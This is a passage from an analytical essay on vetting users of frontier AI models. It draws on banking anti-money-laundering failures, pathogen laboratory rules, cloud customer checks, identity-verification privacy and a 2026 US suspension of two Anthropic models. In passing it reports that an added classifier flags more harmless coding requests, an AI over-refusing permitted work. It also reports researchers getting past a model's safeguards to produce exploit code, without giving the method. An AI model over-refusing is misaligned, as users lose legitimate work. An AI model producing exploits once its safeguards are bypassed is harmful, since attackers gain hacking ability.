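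Criminals noticed, and three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them processed more than $470 million, largely in cash, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep the deposits going through. Five employees conspired with another network and issued dozens of ATM cards that it used to withdraw money in Colombia. FinCEN describes an employee who took bribes to open accounts for shell companies. It also found that the bank had left the name of one launderer, Da Ying Sze, off more than 500 cash reports, although he often carried the money into branches in bags.

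Some staff recognized the problem and called the bank an "easy target" in internal messages. The bank decided to close some suspicious accounts, but more than $5 billion passed through them after that decision. It also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. A larger training budget would not have fixed this, because the employees who noticed something wrong could not make the bank act.

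An inspector could have examined the 8 percent of transactions that TD Bank monitored, found the work satisfactory and missed the main failure, which was that the bank didn't monitor the rest. Anyone who inspects an AI developer should therefore ask what share of approved customers' traffic the classifiers scan, what share of the flags a person reviews, and how long a banned account keeps working. These figures are harder to fake than a policy document, and the developer should already have them.

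Fines correct the incentive only if they are large enough and likely enough. If proper monitoring would have cost TD Bank an extra $100 million a year (an invented figure), a $3 billion penalty would have justified the expense only if the chance of incurring it was above 3.3 percent a year. The bank's failures lasted nearly a decade. FinCEN had penalized it in 2013 for failing to file suspicious activity reports, but that evidently changed too little.

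Even a small penalty can matter when companies expect none. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. But more reports are not necessarily better ones, and fear of penalties is partly why banks now file so many defensive reports.

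Besides fines, the TD Bank settlement imposed independent monitors, for three years under the Justice Department and four under FinCEN. For the first time, FinCEN also ordered a review of which employees were involved in the failures or did not report them. Such a review may do more than a fine to make sure that vetting is done, since shareholders pay the fine and the executives who held down the budget may have left by then.

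HSBC had made a similar mistake earlier, and in December 2012 the British bank agreed to pay $1.92 billion after drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through its US branch. The Justice Department said that the branch had put Mexico in its lowest risk category despite plain evidence of drug money there, and so failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the bank reformed, and did so five years later. Senate investigators found that US examiners had identified more than 80 problems in the bank's controls over about five years without taking formal action against it, so HSBC had little reason to fear their inspections.

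A risk label caused much of the damage at HSBC because the bank's software applied it automatically to every payment. AI developers that monitor some customer tiers less closely than others run the same risk, since a single decision to put a group of customers in the wrong tier could leave thousands of accounts without adequate monitoring.

### Rules on paper and money recovered

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grades countries separately on whether they have the right laws and whether those laws work. In 2022, it reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36 percent in 2012 (Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards*, 2022). But many countries still struggled to prosecute large cross-border cases and to stop criminals from using anonymous shell companies. In Europe, the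 regional body Moneyval found only moderate effectiveness on average in the 34 jurisdictions it monitors, and supervision of the financial sector was one of the weakest areas (eucrim's *Moneyval*).

Some of this gap may close with time, since countries can pass a law faster than they can train investigators. But the shell company experiments suggest that it has not closed quickly, because firms were no better at asking for identification in 2020 and 2021 than a decade earlier.

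Ronald Pol's paper *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that the worldwide system affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. According to the paper's figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money each year. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, or roughly $100 for every dollar intercepted.

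Neither of the larger numbers is reliable. Nobody can count criminal income, and Pol describes the data as "poorly validated" in the abstract reprinted in Climateer Invest's *Anti-money laundering* (2021). The cost figure has some support. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $274.1 billion for 2022, but it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. Even with generous corrections to the other numbers, the system would still perform poorly by this measure. If criminals earned only $1 trillion and authorities intercepted $10 billion, the share intercepted would rise to 1 percent.

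A better objection is that recovered money is the wrong measure. It doesn't reflect the profit a drug dealer loses by having to pay a launderer, or the fact that a corrupt official who fears a bank's questions may steal less. Suzanne Snively, who led Transparency International in New Zealand, made a related point about an earlier study by Pol. She argued that nobody could expect rules to stop criminals outright and that they had raised awareness of corruption (RNZ (2018)), though that is a much more modest benefit than governments usually promise.

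Pol also compared countries that applied the rules to lawyers, accountants and estate agents, such as Britain, with countries that did not, such as Australia. He found no material difference in how much criminal money their authorities intercepted. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that these rules are useless, but supporters of the rules have no equally direct evidence that they work. After several decades, governments still can't say what customer checks have prevented, partly because they did not plan at the start to measure it. AI developers could avoid this by recording from the beginning how many impostors each check catches.

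### Inspections of pathogen laboratories

The select agent program has powers that no AI regulator in the United States has. Its inspectors visit each registered laboratory at least once every three years, sometimes without warning. They examine rooms, locks and records and interview staff, using checklists based on the regulations and national biosafety guidelines. The program can suspend a laboratory's registration, which stops its work with the agents at once, and the government can fine an organization up to $500,000 per violation.

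GAO reviewed these inspections in 2017 and found that the program had never formally assessed which laboratory activities were the most dangerous. Outside experts and laboratory staff told GAO that inspectors spent too much time counting vials and reading inventory records, which left less time for other parts of safety. Counting vials is also poor protection against theft, because bacteria and viruses multiply. A thief can take a tiny amount from a vial and grow more without changing the count.

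Counting vials is attractive because two inspectors will get the same answer. An inspector of a trusted access program would be tempted to count completed applications for the same reason. That number matters, but a complete application with excellent paperwork could still come from a front company.

GAO also found that the program was not fully independent, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run it, both have laboratories that it regulates. They had arranged to inspect each other's laboratories. This helps, but agencies that depend on each other's goodwill may still hesitate to be harsh.

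#### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to other laboratories, which used them to develop and test detectors. In May 2015, a company in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples. Investigators found that Dugway had been sending live spores for about a decade to nearly 200 laboratories around the world. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

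Under its procedure, Dugway irradiated each batch, tested a portion for growth and released the batch if nothing grew. But the dose was not always high enough for the number of spores, and the test was too weak to reveal this. For example, if ten live spores are scattered through a batch and a laboratory tests 5 percent of it, the chance of finding none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The batch would then pass, and the records would correctly show that the laboratory had tested it.

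The rules made the error harder to discover because once a laboratory declared anthrax dead, the material no longer counted as a select agent. Shipments then needed no approval, and recipients needed no registration. In 2016, GAO found that the select agent program knew of 10 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely, and GAO identified 11 more. In 2017, the government began requiring laboratories to prove that their method of killing pathogens works and to certify what they ship.

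An inspector with a checklist could confirm that Dugway followed its procedure, but would need an independent test of the spores to know whether the procedure worked. Similarly, a record that software examined an AI user's passport and face does not show how many forgeries the software accepted.

#### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the small city of Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and refrigerators full of biological samples. The company that ran it sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. Labels on the samples listed at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and the parasite that causes malaria.

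The CDC concluded from the labels that the site held no select agents. A House committee criticized the agency for not testing the samples, because many containers had no label or a coded one and local officials reported a freezer marked "Ebola". The contents of the unlabeled containers remain unknown.

Select agent inspectors had never visited the Reedley laboratory because the company had never registered. If it really had no select agents, it did not need to register, since no federal law requires a private laboratory without federal funding to report that it works with most other pathogens. Better inspections would not have uncovered the laboratory, because the inspectors worked from a list of registered sites. It was discovered through an officer who enforced building rules.

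If an AI regulator inspected only the companies that run trusted access programs, it would visit Anthropic and OpenAI, which vet users, but could similarly miss a reseller that gives strangers access to the same models.

### Who inspects AI developers

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law requiring AI developers to vet their models' users. The closest rules either require developers to explain how they manage risk or apply to companies that provide computing power.

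| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it requires concerning customers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | Reducing serious risks; the Code lists vetted access as one possible method |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No vetting; large developers must publish and follow their own safety framework |
| New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Mainly transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports |
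| US cloud customer rule, proposed in January 2024 | Not final | Cloud companies would identify foreign customers |
| US remote access rule, November 2026 | In force | A license for AI chips in data centers that serve large customers based in certain countries |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets its criteria. The Code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users and filtering a model's answers, so a developer could comply without vetting any users if it reduced the risks in another way. The Code is more definite about background checks on staff who could access the parameters of an unreleased model.

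Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act. The Commission could use these powers to examine a trusted access program closely. But it would have to judge the program against a general duty to reduce risk, because the Act sets no standard for vetting.

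California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle as trusting companies to design suitable practices while government bodies verify their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same subjects.

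Under SB 53, a promise to vet users becomes enforceable once a developer puts it in its framework. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as one (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Enforcement gives developers a reason to promise little, because a commitment to review every flagged account within 24 hours is much easier to break than one to review accounts "as appropriate". The maximum fine per violation is about one three-thousandth of what TD Bank paid.

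Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law limits this term to grave events, such as a catastrophe that a model helped cause. If an impostor got approved and used a model to rob one company, the developer would usually not have to tell the state. A vetting program could therefore fail every week without the state receiving a report.

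Defenders of SB 53 see it as a first step that produces evidence for later rules. Singer and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to set detailed requirements now, and that waiting would leave people exposed. This is a good argument against writing one particular identity check into law, since forgers would learn to get around it, but a weaker one against making developers publish how many applicants they approve, refuse and later remove. Those figures would stay useful however the technology changed.

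Verification also requires people who understand the models, and such people are scarce. Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean inspectors may examine former colleagues or future employers.

A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Even if the law didn't mention vetting, a duty of care could push developers to vet users, because a victim's lawyer could argue that any careful company would have checked the attacker.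 Courts would then decide what counts as an adequate check, probably years after the attack.

#### How reviewers rate the frameworks

In a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use in the group for each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

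Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 frameworks got no points for internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Most developers also used phrases such as "may consider" about important decisions, including whether to pause development. The reviewers concluded that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

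These grades measure what companies had written by 2025. A developer could vet its users well despite a low score, or badly despite a high one. TD Bank, for example, had respectable paperwork but vetted its customers poorly. The criteria also cover risk management as a whole, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent is not a grade for its customer checks. The findings on oversight still matter for vetting, because a company without an independent auditor has nobody whose job is to notice if reviewers approve every application from a large customer. TD Bank's experience suggests that an auditor is not enough, since its internal auditors raised the alarm and executives did not act.

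### Customer checks by cloud companies

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to run KYC checks. The aim was to learn who was training powerful models and to stop foreign militaries from renting chips they could not legally buy. The checks would apply only to customers using at least as much computing power as it took to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers would verify these customers' identities and beneficial owners, ask what the project was for, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government.

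The high threshold keeps the checks affordable. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so even a $100,000 investigation of the customer would add only 0.2 percent. Trusted access programs can't spend nearly that much on a security researcher with an ordinary subscription. Cloud providers already bill by the hour, so they can measure usage without reading anyone's data. They can also cut off a customer's access, whereas a seller can't take back a chip that has left the country.

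Egan and Heim expected customers to evade the threshold by splitting a project among several accounts or providers, as bank customers split cash deposits. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. A customer's stated purpose is also hard to verify, because some cloud services prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. A follow-up paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*, argues that providers could use information they mostly already have to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. That would expose some lies about the type of work, but it wouldn't reveal what the model was for.

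In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a broader rule that would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs and collect KYC information. The rule would have applied to foreign customers no matter how little computing power they rented. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

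The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that such checks are costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for the checks, but its second objection is somewhat plausible because false accounts are cheap. A criminal who needs one cheap server for a week can borrow an identity or rent from another country. This objection applies much less to Egan and Heim's version, in which a provider would thoroughly examine a few very large customers.

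The department stopped taking comments on April 29, 2024, and has not finalized the rule. In the spring of 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as under review. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The other order, from 2021, concerns foreign hackers' use of American servers.

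The government has since regulated part of the same business through export controls. Since 2009, the bureau had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore use chips in a third country even though nobody could legally ship those chips to them. On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect four days later.

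Sellers now need a license to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license or may face restrictions on future supplies.

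The rule gives chip sellers and data centers a strong reason to find out who owns their large customers, since they can lose their supply of chips if they get it wrong. Deliberately avoiding the facts is a poor defense, because US export law treats it as knowledge. But the rule makes them ask where a customer is based, not what the customer intends, and a front company that hides its owners could still pass. The rule also does not cover a criminal who pays for an ordinary AI subscription without renting chips, so whether anyone checks that person still depends on the developer.

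## Wrongful refusals, privacy and political control of access

Fines push a company to check its customers more carefully, but turning away everyone who seems risky is often cheaper. Bankers call this de-risking. The U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) defines it as cutting ties "indiscriminately with broad categories of customers" instead of managing the risk each customer poses.

### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

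The Treasury published its first strategy on de-risking in April 2023, on orders from Congress. It found that banks decide whether to de-risk mainly on the basis of profit. Suppose a charity sends money to clinics in a war zone and pays its bank $1,000 a year in fees. If checking its transfers properly takes 30 hours of staff time a year at $100 an hour, the bank loses $2,000 a year on the account. The charity can't solve this by proving its honesty, because the bank would still have to pay staff to examine the proof.

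The customers most affected include charities that work in dangerous places, small money transmitters that immigrants use to send wages home, and banks in poorer countries that do little business with American banks. Assistant Secretary Elizabeth Rosenberg told officials from five other countries that de-risking harms remittances, humanitarian aid and poorer regions (U.S. Treasury, 2023). De-risking can also weaken the fight against crime, since people who lose their bank may move money through unmonitored channels.

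Banks can make individually reasonable decisions that add up to an unreasonable result. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* cites Somali-American money transmitters, which could not get adequate banking services because nearly all banks had reached the same conclusion about them. It argues that the government will have to find ways to share the risk with banks. *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, from the law firm Davis Polk, criticizes the Treasury for playing down how official concern about money laundering drives banks to drop customers.

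AI users have fewer alternatives than bank customers. The United States has thousands of banks, but only a few companies sell the most capable models, so two refusals could shut a security researcher out of most of the market.

### How the select agent rules changed research

Vetting also imposes costs on the people it approves. In *Sweeping controls on select agents*, Brickley reported estimates that the 2002 rules on dangerous pathogens would cost each affected institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year.

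In 2010, Dias and colleagues tried to measure what the rules had done to science. Their study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and traced which scientists and institutions had worked together. It then compared the number of papers with the research money recorded in federal funding databases. As a control, the researchers did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the number of papers per million dollars, from which the last column follows:

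| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Scientists in the field published more papers each year, new researchers joined, and more institutions took part. But many of the newcomers soon left, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper cost far more than before.

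Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. If anthrax and Ebola costs would otherwise have risen at the same rate as *Klebsiella* costs, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research each group did, or for the rising price of laboratory animals and of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. The government greatly increased funding after the anthrax letters, and a sudden increase in funding may produce fewer papers per dollar. Since the same law covered both pathogens, the much larger increase for anthrax suggests that something besides the rules also raised costs.

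Scientists' accounts make it likely that the rules caused part of the increase. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant that some researchers said paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going to cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said clearance to enter a high-containment laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998 but took new staff six to nine months by 2010. She said her group also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. But her laboratory also had to follow stricter Army rules, so these delays were probably longer than at a university.

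Select agent rules sometimes stopped useful work. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes John Galgiani, a microbiologist in Arizona whose research on Valley fever was halted over security clearance. The disease strikes about 50,000 people a year. The government later took the fungus that causes it off the select agent list, so the restriction probably added little security.

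Most of these scientists did not object to vetting itself. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the FBI's check of individuals the most effective part of the rules. Respondents to other surveys complained about cost, delays, foreign partnerships and the tedium of counting samples. This is fairly encouraging for AI developers, because it suggests that honest specialists will accept vetting if the daily paperwork stays light.

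The rules also closed a legal gap. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by faxing a supplier a false laboratory letterhead. The supplier shipped three vials to his home, and no law forbade him to have them. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, but without comparable records from before the rules, nobody can say how many thefts the rules prevented.

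### Who struggles to qualify for AI programs

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI approves freelance penetration testers for offensive work, because both reserve that access for organizations. Forming a company helps only some of them, since Anthropic makes a new firm wait a year unless it has a recognized credential. A talented beginner could know as much as the staff of an approved firm and have no way to show it.

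The cost of checks also works against small customers of AI developers. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends three hours on an application, the $300 bill exceeds a year's revenue from a $20-a-month subscriber. The same review costs only 0.3% of the revenue from a company that pays $100,000 a year. Developers therefore have a reason to exclude whole categories of small applicants, as banks do, even if they believe most are honest. Closer checks would not necessarily be kinder to applicants, since almost everyone that even an accurate test flagged would be innocent.

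A customer's location can matter more than their conduct. OpenAI limited its specialized biology models to American customers at launch, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A vaccine researcher in China therefore has no way to apply, even with an excellent record. Some scientists in this position turn to unauthorized resellers, as dozens did on the platform where Anthropic found the chikungunya proposal. Excluding a whole country may keep out some dangerous users, but it also gives resellers honest customers whose traffic can hide that of dangerous users.

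Security companies also have a commercial complaint. They now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and technology. Axios reported in June 2026 that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos. An early advantage can grow, because a firm with access finds more flaws, which improves its reputation and its next application for access. A rival without access has less to show when it applies.

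Anthropic responds that it starts cautiously and widens access as its safeguards improve. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that its safeguards might divert some legitimate security work to a weaker model. Anthropic widened access to Mythos in June and again in October, which partly supports its claim. But it also profits from selling restricted models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it favors applicants for their security work or their spending.

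RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Anthropic's published criteria are more detailed than OpenAI's, but recourse is weak at both companies. People who fail Anthropic's identity check can reapply or contact the company, but either way they are dealing with the company that made the decision. OpenAI's biodefense program gives no detailed feedback, so rejected applicants can only guess what to change. The select agent program does publish its grounds for refusal and the number of appeals, although applicants rarely win them.

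### What identity checks collect

Anthropic announced a privacy policy change in June 2026 that many users read as a new demand for their passports. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the policy, under which verification data can include an image of the identity document, the number and date of birth on it, a photo or video of the user, and the result of the check. The data can also include a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software uses to match a face.

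Anthropic spokesperson Thariq Shihipar said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The identity check gave these users a way to appeal. This is better than a ban, but someone whom a classifier flagged by mistake must submit a passport and an image of their face to correct the company's error. The policy says only that Anthropic may ask for verification "in certain circumstances", and the company's help pages also mention routine checks, so users had some reason to expect a wider requirement than Shihipar described.

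Many of the objections concerned Persona, the company that runs the checks. Its backers include Founders Fund, the investment firm led by Peter Thiel, which has also invested in Anthropic. Discord, a chat service, had chosen Persona to check users' ages in February 2026 and dropped it after similar complaints. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied at the time that Thiel was not on the board and had no role in operations. Some users cared strongly, but their online protests don't establish how common their view was. The Gizmodo article *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* describes rumors connecting the policy to the government's ban on Fable 5. Shihipar denied any link.

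The risk of a leak is a stronger objection than who invested in the vendor. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that intruders had accessed ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside company that handled appeals over age checks. Anthropic also uses identity documents for appeals and relies on an outside company. Separately, The Next Web reports that about 2,500 files connected with Persona were accessible on a server authorized for US government use. But nobody has fully described those files, so the incident is weak evidence that Persona exposed anyone's passport.

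Government vetting has led to a much larger leak. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million people's fingerprints. A foreign intelligence service could use similar records from a trusted access program to learn who can use the strongest models for cyberattacks and biology, and therefore whom to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Victims would also be unable to replace a stolen face scan the way they could replace a password.

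Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under that law. Such penalties encourage companies to ask permission, but a user who needs access for work may feel unable to refuse. Deleting the data sooner would protect people better, but a developer that deletes all facial data can no longer recognize a banned user who returns under another name. The developer could compromise by deleting the passport image after approval and keeping only the facial template, in a separate system that few employees can open.

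#### Credentials that prove one fact

Cryptography lets a person prove one fact from an identity document without revealing the rest. In one common design, a government combines each fact about a person, such as "over 18" or "citizen of Canada", with a random number and runs the combination through a one-way function. It then signs the list of results. To prove citizenship, the person reveals that fact and its random number. The developer repeats the calculation, finds the result in the signed list and learns nothing about the other entries.

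Two companies that see the same signed list can still tell that it belongs to the same person. More private designs use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the developer verify that a valid signature exists without seeing it. They can also generate a code that is the same each time the person visits one developer but different at every other company. The developer could ban that code without knowing the person's name.

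A credential that hides its owner's identity would work well for keeping one person from opening hundreds of ordinary accounts. It is less suited to the most dangerous capabilities, because it is easier to lend than one that names its owner, and investigators would have no name after an attack unless the issuer could reveal it under a court order. Someone also has to issue the credential, and although a government can certify citizenship, it usually can't tell whether a person is a competent and honest penetration tester.

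### The government restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made nationality a condition of access to two Anthropic models. At the start of that month, President Trump had signed an executive order setting out a voluntary plan for government review of AI models. He had postponed signing it on May 21 over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

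Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. It directed the head of the National Security Agency to use a classified testing process to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and to work with officials on selecting those partners. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, criticized the order for still letting companies release powerful models.

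On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On June 12, the company received a Commerce Department letter directing it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

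The order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised companies to trace every internal tool that called the models, because a foreign employee might reach Fable through sales software without logging in to Claude. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately, so the company could not sort users by nationality in time and shut out Americans too.

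On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the government, could use it, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

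Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited return of Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for everyone.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that contains the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

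The settlement also made things harder for honest users. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique behind the directive more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security work.

### Whether the restrictions were justified

The best argument for the directive is that a serious way around Fable's safeguards could have given advanced hacking abilities to anyone with an account. Behind those safeguards, Fable has the same abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The administration feared misuse by military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to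 nuclear weapons. Officials could restore access after a mistaken shutdown but could not take back an exploit, so there was a reasonable case for a pause of a day or two while experts examined the evidence.

The evidence apparently did not justify blocking Fable for 19 days. It came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable withheld almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also rejected the government's case. He said "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis.

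Nationality was also a poor test of the danger the government described. An American criminal could use a way around the safeguards just as well as a foreigner could, and a foreign agent could borrow an American's account. The directive also barred British and Canadian defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted. A nationality rule makes more sense for keeping technology from a rival government, but that aim gave the government little reason to treat allied citizens like Chinese ones.

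Other critics objected to how the government made its decisions. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the government was choosing who got the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight". Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

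Some of the suspicion came from an earlier dispute, in which the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute gave officials a possible motive for punishing Anthropic, but the limits on OpenAI's model two weeks later suggest that they were also worried about the technology.

Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI. RUSI contrasts the American order, whose threshold is classified, with the EU AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model. Adversaries could learn from a published threshold which capabilities worry the government most, but excluded customers cannot challenge a standard that is kept secret.

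RUSI also warns that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. Early approval can bring contracts and prestige, while refusing a request can invite pressure, so a "voluntary" arrangement may leave little choice. The government still takes part in reviewing applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. If officials used that role to reward political allies, an honest applicant could pass every published check and still be refused, and outsiders would find it hard to tell favoritism from a security concern.

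## What vetting achieves when similar models are freely available

Vetting takes honest users' time, reduces their privacy and sometimes denies them access, so it is justified only if it also hinders attackers. Critics doubt that it does, because an attacker who fails a check can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. Nobody can then ban that user, read the requests or take the model back. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with them that it was too late to reserve the capabilities behind such attacks for well-meaning users. The value of vetting depends on how much worse the open-weight models are, and at which tasks.

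### How far open models lag behind

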